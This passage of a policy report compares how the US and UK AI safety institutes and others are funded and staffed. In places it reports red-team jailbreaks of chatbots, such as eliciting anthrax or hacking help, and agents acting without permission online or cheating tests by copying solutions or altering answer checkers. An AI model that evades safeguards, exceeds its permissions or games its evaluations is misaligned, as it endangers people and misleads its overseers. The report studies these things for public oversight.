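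The dismissals still showed potential recruits that the job could be insecure. NIST dismissed the employees after a federal court in California had ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to order agencies to fire people, and after other agencies had begun taking staff back. One dismissed employee said that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it", according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025).

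In May 2024 the Commerce Department's inspector general found that NIST had exceeded its hiring goals for its chip offices, though it lacked a full workforce plan. So NIST can recruit quickly when it has money and political backing. But growing fast is risky for the institute, because staff who are hired together are also on probation together. Ten months after the inspector general's finding, most of the dismissals were in the chip offices.

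The number of posts in NIST's research account also fell, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, although the AI programme gained 12. As a result, the institute has fewer colleagues to ask for help with statistics, chemistry or biology.

The clearest losses since then have been at the top. The White House removed one director within days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months after taking the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over temporarily. In November the institute still had no permanent leader and others had left, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CNA reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, nearly a tenth of the institute's staff of 35. They might keep doing the same work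 there, but the people they manage would have to adjust to yet another change.

A permanent director matters for hiring because an engineer considering a large pay cut will want to know who will choose the projects. An acting director who also runs the rest of NIST can't promise much about next year.

### What the government can pay

Most federal employees are on a general pay scale with 15 grades. In 2025, the top step of the top grade paid $195,200 in Washington. NIST has its own broad pay bands, which give managers more freedom to reward good work, but the institute still can't pay more than that for an ordinary post. In December 2025, NIST advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 (*Apply on USAJobs*). Federal salaries rose by 1% in 2026, and NIST's budget for 2027 assumes no rise.

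An experienced engineer at a leading AI company can earn several times the bottom of that range, and often gets shares as well. Suppose a company offers someone $500,000 a year, which would not be extraordinary. The institute's highest ordinary salary is 39% of that, and the difference over four years is about $1.2 million. Some people will accept the lower pay for the sake of the work, especially if they have already made money in the industry, but a young researcher with debts and a family will find it harder.

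NIST can pay more through special senior posts for scientists and technical specialists. Its scientific and professional staff in these posts cost an average of $290,157 each in 2026, including benefits. Without the 35% that NIST adds for benefits, the average salary is about $215,000. That is about $20,000 above the ordinary maximum, which helps but won't change many people's decisions about working at NIST.

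The institute can also offer staff the chance to test several companies' unreleased models, work with the intelligence agencies and see classified evidence that no university could show them. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists flexible hours and offices in San Francisco and Washington, and describes the institute as "a startup within government". The December advertisement also promised research papers for publication, which researchers need if they may later want a university job. That promise has been worth less since June 2026, when the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments. The 2027 budget would make it harder still for federal scientists to publish, because agencies could pay for publication only if a law required it or an agency had approved it in advance.

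### The ways in, and who pays

The institute has several ways to bring people in besides ordinary recruitment. Some solve the pay problem by keeping the person on another employer's payroll.

| Route | Who pays the person | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or direct hire | NIST | Salary stops at about $195,200 |
| Senior scientific post | NIST | Pays only a little more |
| Critical technical expert | NIST | The authority is temporary |
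| Assignment from a university or non-profit | The home employer or NIST, or both | The person is expected to go back |
| Loan from another agency | Usually the lending agency | The agency can recall them |
| Guest researcher | Usually an outside employer | NIST has less control over their time |

Direct hire lets NIST choose a qualified candidate without the usual ranking when it has a severe shortage. NIST used it for a 2026 vacancy, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. The post still had conditions that would surprise someone from a technology company. Applicants had to qualify through experience, so a doctorate alone wasn't enough. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition, but the new employee might have to serve a one-year trial. The job would then end automatically unless an official certified in writing that keeping the person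 advanced the public interest.

Under these terms, employees lose their jobs unless a manager acts to keep them, rather than staying by default as in most jobs. If the institute doubled its staff in a year, half its people could be in this position at once, and they would have good reason to avoid questions that might annoy a minister.

NIST can hire critical technical experts outside the normal process under an authority that was due to expire in 2027. A bill from the previous Congress would have extended it to 2029, according to CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The Future of AI Innovation Act, now before the Senate, would extend it through 2035, according to the unofficial summary on congress.wiki. Without an extension, the institute would lose one of its few special hiring routes just as the White House wants it to expand.

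**Temporary assignments** under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allow universities, state and local governments and some non-profits to lend staff to a federal agency, normally for up to two years and then for up to two more. Companies can't lend staff this way. A professor can keep a university salary and a permanent post to return to, which makes this the most attractive route for many academics.

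Such assignments suit some work better than others. A visiting statistician could design the analysis for the pathogen trial and leave after 18 months without much harm. But if the only person who understands the institute's test software goes back to a university, the next visitor may spend half their stay learning how it works.

NIST has been slow to find out which of its methods work. In February 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that NIST track how often it offered incentive payments and whether they helped. It also recommended succession planning and a hiring strategy for the whole agency. The 2027 budget submission listed all three recommendations as still open, with a target date of September 2026. In March 2026, NIST was asking its outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster.

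### Old employers and future ones

Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part officially in a matter that would affect their own financial interests, their spouse's, or those of any organisation that employs them or is negotiating to hire them. The law generally covers people on temporary assignment from a university too. Separate ethics rules usually bar new employees for a year from cases involving their last employer, unless an official gives permission. An outside employer normally can't top up a federal salary as a reward for government work.

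At an institute that tests AI models, these rules cause the most difficulty for the most useful recruits. An engineer who helped build a company's safeguards knows where they are weak, but may own shares in the company. The engineer would then have to sell the shares, get a waiver or stay out of tests that affect their value. Selling can be difficult when the company isn't listed on a stock exchange.

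Suppose the institute has six people who can test a model's hacking skills. Two left the model's developer less than a year ago, one still owns shares in it, and another is discussing a job there. Only the other two can work on that developer's next model without special permission. Losing four people would be a smaller problem for a team of 20. A small institute therefore needs more people than its workload alone would require, so that someone without a conflict of interest is available.

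Anyone hired for the 2026 vacancy must report their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year after that. The reports are confidential, so outsiders have to trust NIST's ethics officials to read them carefully. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office recommended that NIST also collect and review information on other jobs and research funding from its domestic associates, the outside researchers who work with the agency but aren't employed by it. NIST accepted the recommendation but had not finished carrying it out when it submitted its 2027 budget.

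The law deals with future employers only once job talks have begun. An engineer on a four-year appointment may expect to work for an AI developer afterwards and be reluctant to embarrass one, long before there is a job offer to declare. Better pay and permanent posts would reduce that reluctance. A total ban on joining AI companies later would reduce it more, but would probably drive away most candidates.

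### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress published its estimate in May 2026. It sorted the tasks that the White House and the commerce secretary had given the US institute into four areas and estimated how many people each area needed. It budgeted $195,200 per person and multiplied that by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $351,000 each.

The four areas add up to $52 million. Dividing each area's cost by $351,000 gives almost exactly a whole number of people, 148 in total. The think tank then adds support staff and overhead worth 10% of staff costs. Contracts and grants add 10% of the new total, and computing adds 8% of that same total. The table's figure for leadership and support is what is left when we work back from $84 million.

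| Item | Cost in millions | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 | 29 |
| Leadership and support | $12.7 | 36 |
| Further overhead | $6.5 | – |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 | – |
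| Computing | $5.7 | – |
| **Total** | **$84.0** | **184** |

The $84 million estimate doesn't quite match the think tank's stated assumption of one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. That ratio would mean 15 to 25 support employees and a total of $74 million to $79 million, while reaching $84 million would take one for every four. The additional support employees may be leaders and staff who brief other agencies, and the think tank does say "up to" $84 million.

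By the same method, the limited version would cost $26 million and employ about 57 people. They could run the core tests for cyberattacks, weapons and backdoors on new American and foreign models, and meet twice a year with outside experts. The full version could also work with the intelligence agencies and help set up a proposed centre where banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks, but the limited version's staff would have little time for either.

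The White House's $27 million request is close to the limited version. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) gives the figure as $28 million, probably because it counts almost $1 million of routine adjustments twice. The request also helps check the think tank's arithmetic, because NIST lists the 34 new posts one by one.

### Testing the assumptions

NIST plans to pay its new specialists $143,913 or $169,279 and its administrators $77,771. The average for all 34 is about $145,500, a quarter less than the $195,200 the think tank assumes. If NIST could fill every post at its own average, the think tank's method would put the cost of a full institute at about $63 million. But the institute already finds it hard to compete for staff, so it should probably not plan on lower salaries.

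The Institute for Progress admits that assuming one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. These errors partly cancel out. If 30 of the 184 staff were senior scientists earning $215,000 and 20 were administrators earning $78,000, the total would fall by only about $4 million.

Raising the salaries of 30 experts from $195,200 to $400,000 would add about $6 million, or 7% of the full budget. For these experts, the legal limits on pay are a bigger obstacle than the cost, so a bill that let the institute pay them the higher salary might help it more than one that let it hire 30 more people on ordinary terms.

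The allowance for overhead looks generous. The think tank took its multiplier of 1.8 from NIST's ratio of internal running costs to salaries. That ratio should already include most overhead, so adding another 10% may count some of it twice. Without the extra 10%, the estimate drops to about $76 million.

Computing is the weakest part of the estimate because its cost depends much more on the number of models and the length of the tests than on the number of staff. A test of AI agents with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and a computing cost of $100 an attempt would cost $200,000 to run once on one model. The full institute's $5.7 million would pay for 28 such runs a year, and the limited institute's $1.8 million for eight or nine. Short question-and-answer tests cost far less, and developers may provide free access to their own models. Even so, an institute that wants to run long tests on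 every important model could easily need double the 8%.

NIST's plan would depend much more on contractors than the think tank's. In the first year, NIST would spend only $5.1 million of the extra $16 million on pay and benefits, partly because it expects the new posts to be vacant a quarter of the time. Research contracts, other outside services and grants would take $5.9 million, or 37%, compared with less than 9% in the think tank's plan. The two plans still cost about the same per post, $472,000 and $456,000, which makes the overall figure of $84 million more believable.

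The new posts include two specialists in cyber offence and two physical scientists but nobody with the title of biologist, although one of the research scientists could be a biologist. The institute might have to rely on its existing staff, another agency or a contractor for the pathogen trial. NIST expects the extra money to raise the number of published reports on leading models from four to eight in 2027, and from five to twelve by 2029. Those targets favour quick tests over a laboratory trial that produces one report in two years.

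### How fast it could grow, and the $850 million comparison

Money alone wouldn't get the institute to 184 staff soon. Lawfare reports that the Biden administration's hiring drive had brought 250 AI practitioners into the federal government by October 2024, and a full institute would need almost three-quarters of that number. If it started with 35 people, hired 34 a year and lost nobody, it would pass 184 in the fifth year. If 15% of the staff left each year, it would take about ten years, so keeping people matters as much as hiring them. NIST might hire faster, as the chip offices did.

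The Institute for Progress's figure of $850 million a year for matching Britain's share of public spending doesn't hold on a straightforward comparison. Reports by the Associated Press and Transformer imply that the British institute's budget is about $80 million and almost $90 million, so roughly $85 million. For $850 million to be the same share, the American government would have to spend ten times as much in total as the British one.

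The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, roughly four times the British public sector's £1.3 trillion (about $1.75 trillion), which gives about $340 million. The British total includes local government, so a fairer comparison would add American states and cities. That raises the ratio to about six and the result to around $500 million, still well short of the think tank's $850 million. The think tank doesn't show its calculation, but one way to get near its figure is to leave pensions, benefits and debt interest out of the British total while keeping them in the American one.

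The $84 million estimate is much more useful, but it covers only work that others have chosen. The think tank estimated the staff needed to carry out tasks from the commerce secretary and from the White House's AI Action Plan, which alone gave the institute 17. An institute that filled every post could still have nobody free when its own scientists notice a risk that isn't on the list. To keep the equivalent of a tenth of the 148 specialists free for such questions, the institute would need about 15 more people, at roughly $7 million a year.

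## How have other countries funded and staffed theirs, and what did they get for it?

Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States does. The British plan is £60 million a year, or about $80 million, while Congress provides $10 million. The UK institute has more published tests of new models, and developers credit it with finding more weaknesses in their systems. But it has also had political support, early access to models and freedom to publish, so its record doesn't show what the US institute would gain from the same budget. Most other countries have chosen cheaper designs that borrow staff or rely on outside researchers.

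### What Britain has paid

The British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models in 2023 and turned the taskforce into the UK institute that November. At the time, the US institute had no money of its own.

The idea for the UK institute came from a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. So the companies whose models the institute now tests helped convince the government that it needed one.

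DSIT, the science and technology department that ran the institute until July 2026, budgeted £66 million for it for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The four-year total of £240 million matches the figure that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets several years ahead.

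The department described the £60 million as enough to "maintain current operations". That is 9% less than the year before, and if prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in the last year of the plan will buy what about £57 million buys in the first. Tests of AI agents are also getting longer and more expensive.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but gave no period for spending it. Spread evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, the money would raise the annual budget to £100 million. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit could take some urgent work off the institute, though it will probably try to hire the same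 people.

American accounts of the British budget differ because writers use figures from different years. The £66 million is worth about $88 million, and the £60 million about $80 million. The New York Times figure of £360 million is much larger because it covers the government's total backing, not one year.

The length of the British plan may matter as much as its size. A manager in London can start a three-year study with a fair idea of the budget in its last year, while the US institute's stopgap funding runs out on 11 December 2026. However, DSIT called the British figures a guide, and said it would move money away from programmes that underspent or did not deliver the expected results.

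No law protects the institute either. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* presents the move as part of strengthening the centre of government, with a new AI taskforce beside the prime minister. The move brings the institute closer to the people who can act on its findings, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

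### A salary ceiling much like the American one

The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and also lists policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is probably higher. Transformer puts it at more than three times the staff of the American institute, which fits a US staff of about 35.

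Most salary offers at the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. The institute reaches these figures by adding a technical allowance to a civil service salary. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 almost doubles the basic salary of £74,605. This lets the government compete for specialists without raising the salaries of everyone else in the same grade. The employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the basic salary, so at the top level it is about £21,600, compared with £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

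That top salary is worth about $195,000, almost the same as the US institute's ordinary pay cap of $195,200, so better pay can't explain why the UK institute is so much larger. More likely, it could afford to offer more jobs. The same salary is also more competitive in London than in San Francisco, and the UK institute can consider applicants of any nationality, while most US federal jobs are open only to citizens. Xander Davies, an American who leads one of its red teams, went to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

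Recruiting is still hard. According to The Star, many employees turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, and some describe their time at the institute as a government "tour of duty". Staff who see the job as temporary tend to leave, so the institute will have to keep replacing them.

Resolving conflicts of interest can also cost recruits a lot of money. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. His stake would have grown by less because later investors would have diluted it, but few people with a mortgage, as Hogarth says he has, would sell such a stake lightly.

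Salaries take a small part of the budget. If 100 specialists earned £110,000 each, their pay and pensions would cost about £13 million a year, or roughly a fifth of a £60 million budget. Two hundred would cost less than half. The rest can pay for support staff, computing, outside experts and grants, all of which an institute needs to start a project that no partner has offered to fund.

### What the computers are for

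The UK institute has priority access to the government's AI Research Resource and exascale supercomputing programme, together worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares this computing with other researchers, so the value should not be counted as part of its budget.

Public supercomputers are most useful for research on open-weight models. The most advanced closed models usually run on servers the developer owns or rents, so the institute needs the developer's permission to test them, however many computers it has.

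The computing budget also affects test results. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, an AI agent attempting a 30-step attack on a simulated company network might reach only step 8 with $20 of computing but finish with $500. An institute that could afford only the $20 test would report that the model can't carry out an attack that a criminal could complete with it for $500. The institute advises reading every estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it.

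### Who chooses the questions in London

UK ministers set the institute's broad subject, and the institute decides most of the detail. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A ministerial statement to Parliament also gave it a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This political steering resembles in some respects what the US administration did to the NIST consortium a few weeks later.

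The British institute can study risks that are not yet fully understood, whereas the US institute must concentrate on "demonstrable risks". In DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore such risks even though nobody yet knew their full extent. A British scientist who wants to study whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test can therefore cite the letter to justify the work, and the institute does study this question.

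It publishes a research agenda, so outsiders can compare its plans with its results and ask why a subject has disappeared. Its research areas include:

- how much models help with cyberattacks, and how well safeguards prevent misuse;
- whether models behave as their developers intend, and how people could control them if they don't;
- whether models can do AI research, copy themselves or evade control;
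- how AI could influence people's opinions and reduce their autonomy;
- how society can cope as essential services come to depend on AI.

Few customers would pay a testing company to study the last two. The list also goes well beyond the tests a government needs before next month's release.

New recruits may also change the agenda. In its recruitment notice, the institute invites researchers whose ideas don't fit any of its current workstreams, provided the ideas concern ways of controlling and investigating AI agents more than a year from now. It doesn't promise them a job, but an institute that looks for questions missing from its own list is less likely to depend on partners to suggest them. The institute can also offer more than £15 million in grants, some through the Alignment Project, which Greenberg reports also involves companies and philanthropists.

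The institute's freedom has limits. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It says its work with developers gives it privileged access to how they build their models, while the New York Times reported that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train them. Both could be true if developers explain their general approach but withhold the data and methods. The institute could then study how a finished model behaves more easily than why.

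Parliament has also had some trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for one, and that the date it was then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Such meetings are one of the few ways elected members can question the institute's choice of work, though a busy institute may see them as a distraction.

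### Seven cheaper or different designs

No other country has copied the whole British model. The table lists the arrangements governments announced when they set up their institutes, and some of these arrangements have since changed.

| Institute | Host | Money or staff at the start | Who sets the priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 140 staff planned | The Commission, under the AI Act |
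| Canada | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | Government for some projects, researchers for others |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Staff largely on loan | Several ministries together |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre | The centre and its government funders |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned | The science ministry and the host |
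| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Partners' staff | The IT ministry, with proposals from partners |
| Australia | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million to set it up | The department |

**The EU AI Office** has legal powers that the others lack. It can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself if the documents don't settle the matter, and appoint outside experts to help. From August 2026 the Commission can also fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law also creates work for the office, and staff who have to draft guidance, check compliance and answer companies' lawyers have less time to research questions that the law doesn't mention.

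Its powers also apply to models on the European market, so they are less useful before a release. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing was the UK institute, which had no legal powers but had a good relationship with the company.

**Canada** sends much of its research through CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation that already ran a national AI programme. Academics propose projects and CIFAR helps choose among them, while the National Research Council, a government laboratory, does work the government requests. This gives Canada the use of excellent university researchers who wouldn't join the civil service. But it is slow to respond, because a professor with a two-year grant can't set that work aside when a developer offers access to a model for three weeks. The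 budget is also small, at C$10 million a year (roughly US$7 million) shared between two research programmes.

**Japan** could start its institute quickly because it borrowed officials from government ministries. They know what their ministries need, which helps when the institute writes guidance for hospitals or factories. But they must satisfy two employers and may return to their ministries just as they become good at testing models. Because several ministries set the institute's priorities, it may also find it easier to agree on guidelines they can all use than on one expensive experiment.

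**Singapore and South Korea** added their institutes to existing research bodies. Singapore's host, Nanyang Technological University, already had a centre for research on digital trust, and South Korea's host employs a large staff of engineers. An institute set up this way has laboratories, computers and colleagues from its first day, and doesn't have to create its own payroll system. It also takes on the host's ways of working. Universities reward researchers for publishing new ideas, so researchers there may be reluctant to repeat a useful but dull safety test for the fifth time.

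**India** took this further and gave the research to a network of universities and other partners, coordinated by a small centre. The themes include detecting faked images and reducing bias, and a country with so many languages benefits from having researchers in many places. The network resembles the NIST consortium, except that the Indian government pays for selected projects, which gives the centre more influence over what its partners study. But the centre will still struggle to judge their work if it has few scientists of its own.

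**Australia** opened its institute in 2026 with help from Britain. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, had visited the year before to meet government leaders. Under a May 2026 agreement, the two institutes share information about advanced models, research findings and good testing practice, and can exchange staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. This could be a cheap way for Australia to learn from tests it can't run. However, developers give the UK institute access on confidential terms, and some may not want it to share everything with Australia.

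Any of these arrangements can work well for a government that wants advice, guidelines and steady research. They look weaker for urgent tests of unreleased models, which need a team that already works together and has no other commitments that month.

### What the UK and US institutes produced

The UK institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The institute had received the model early and already had its tests ready. It has given AI models the same tests of cyber skills since 2023, according to *That Mythos moment*, an analysis by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Its staff could therefore compare Mythos with several years of older models, which a new team with a new test could not have done.

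The tests included capture-the-flag challenges, which measure separate skills by having the model break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The institute also uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The longer test is more informative because failing at one step can stop an attacker who is good at the others. However, a simulated network may lack the alert defenders of a real one.

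Its red teams look for ways around the safeguards. In one session that the New York Times watched, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax until an algorithm had sent it thousands of prompts. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It reports them to the developer, who tries to fix them and comes back with the result.

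Developers acknowledge some of this work in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that the UK institute had found, but none from the US institute. This evidence is useful because the companies did not have to disclose the weaknesses. It is incomplete because developers decide what goes into the cards, and the US institute may have reported problems that nobody published.

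In the summer of 2026 the UK institute also reported 10 cases of AI agents acting without permission on the live internet in 122 test runs, according to Callahan's article for the news site Forkast. The cases involved 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. If each case came from a different run, the rate was 8%, with a margin of error from about 4% to 14%.

The 17 actions don't prove that Mythos 5 is the worst offender. It may have had more of the runs, or one bad run may have produced many actions. Callahan also calls the behaviour "goal-directed deception", but the counts alone can't establish that, because an agent can exceed its instructions without trying to deceive anyone. Even so, Callahan says the finding gave two members of the US Congress evidence for their AI Kill Switch Act, so American legislators were relying on a British government body for information about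 American models.

The US institute's best-known work is on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. According to NIST, the institute later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and then GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. These are open-weight models, so the institute could test them without anyone's permission. They also matter to any company considering building a product on a cheap Chinese model.

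The drawback of this choice of subject is that, while American readers can learn from their own government how easily a Chinese model's safeguards can be broken, they often have to rely on the British government for the same information about the models most of them use.

The US institute's study of cheating by AI agents may be worth more than its length suggests. An agent in a capture-the-flag test is supposed to find a security flaw, but if it has internet access it might find a published solution. In a coding test it might alter the program that checks the answers. Either way it gets full marks, and the testers overestimate its skill. If an agent copies online solutions to 15 of 100 tasks and solves 50 of the other 85 itself, it scores 65% overall but only about 59% on the tasks it couldn't copy. Every institute that tests agents, including the British one, has to deal with this problem.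 A count of reports would give the study the same weight as an assessment of a single model that is out of use a year later.

The UK institute has clearly published more about the most advanced models than the US institute has, and covered more subjects. The two are much closer per dollar, because the UK institute has had more than five times the money that the US institute had in 2026 and about three times the staff. However, nobody has a good way to weigh system-card findings against an assessment of DeepSeek.

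### Why the money may not be the reason

Money probably explains part of the difference. It paid for people who could maintain the same cyber tests for three years, and for enough computing power to run long attacks. Without that staff and computing power, six days would not have been enough for Mythos.

But the US institute could do similar work on a small budget when it was allowed to. In November and December 2024, when the US institute was a year old and had about $10 million, the two institutes jointly published pre-release tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The US institute reportedly tested Mythos in April 2026 as well, but the public learned about the model's abilities mainly from the UK institute. In June 2026 the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its assessments, and after that a bigger budget alone could not have closed the gap in published work.

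Political backing also helped the British institute. Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer, and its interim director had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A developer that briefed the institute could expect the prime minister's office to hear about it. In September 2026 Burnham went to the United Nations to argue that the institute should have a leading role in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The US institute had no comparable support, and the White House had removed its director that spring.

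Events in September also showed how much the UK institute depended on access to models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An official said that letting US authorities test first had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model. The institute had the same budget, staff and computers as in the spring, but it could not test Mythos 5.1.

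The damage was limited. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and by 12 October it had resumed testing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Still, the episode makes it hard to credit the institute's earlier results to its budget alone, because a decision in Washington could stop some of its work without cutting that budget.

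Developers invite back an institute that finds real faults, which gives its staff more experience and makes it easier to recruit good people. The £100 million in 2023 may have mattered mostly because it started this process early. If so, a country that spends the same amount now might not get the same results, because developers already have a government tester they know.

The effect of money would be easiest to see if only the budget changed. Britain's additional £120 million comes close to that, but it follows the move to the Cabinet Office and a dispute over access, so any change in the institute's output will have several possible causes. In the United States, the White House's proposed increase to $27 million would be more informative if the institute could also publish its findings. Without that permission, outsiders might see no more reports even if the institute had doubled its work.

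## Can an institute take outside money and keep control of its agenda?

An institute can take money from companies and still choose its own questions, as long as the companies can't pick the projects or stop paying when they dislike the results. Drug companies fund about three-quarters of the US government's reviews of new medicines on roughly these terms, although they also help negotiate what the reviewers promise to do. The US institute could raise money through a foundation, a levy on developers, sales to other agencies or a joint research fund. A levy would probably protect the institute's agenda best, but it would be the hardest to get through Congress.

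### What happens to research when a company pays

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combines 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

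Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to determine whether sponsorship affected them.

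The sponsored studies did as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias may therefore come from choices that the usual quality standards don't cover, such as what to compare a drug with. A company that tests its new painkiller against a weak dose of an old one can run an otherwise sound trial and still get the answer it wants. An AI institute that checks a partner's methods carefully could miss the same problem if the partner chose the question.

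Some of the difference may come from how companies choose which drugs to test, since they may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among 409 trials with industry money, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those that industry funded alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. The second figure might be lower because sharing the cost with a public body reduces bias, or because public bodies prefer questions whose answers are less certain.

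Sponsors can also influence which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of this across several industries. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and showed that companies tend to favour research on products and activities they can sell. Seven used internal company documents, which described how firms had promoted topics that supported their policy and legal positions. The other ten examined researchers' own views and found that they were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

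Food companies, for example, tend to fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, more than studies of whole diets. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a related review in which only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre had disclosed enough about their funding for analysis. More than 40% of the research concerned physical activity. Exercise affects health, so the studies could all be sound and still draw attention away from sugar.

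Not everyone accepts that commercial money has distorted research agendas this much. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites authors who found no significant distortion, and notes that both sides have relied on surveys, interviews and case studies. Researchers may not notice what has influenced them, so their own accounts could understate the problem.

None of this research measures how outside money affects a public testing institute. In a typical sponsored trial, the company chooses the product and often the design, while a government can take a company's money without giving it either choice. The medical studies are a good reason to keep those choices from funders, but they can't be used to estimate how far a given payment would shift an institute's work.

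### How much of AI research companies pay for

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 91.6% of notable AI models in 2025, but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 and six of that year's 100 most-cited papers. Academics still write most of the papers, but they depend on companies for access to many of the systems they study.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted funding acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, industry funded 10% of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The rest named no funder. The industry figure is a lower bound because authors don't always acknowledge their funding, and the data don't cover the boom that followed ChatGPT.

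Counting authors' wider financial ties gives a much higher figure. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier work which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such a tie may be an old grant unrelated to the paper, so 59% is the share of papers that companies could have influenced, and the share they did influence is presumably lower.

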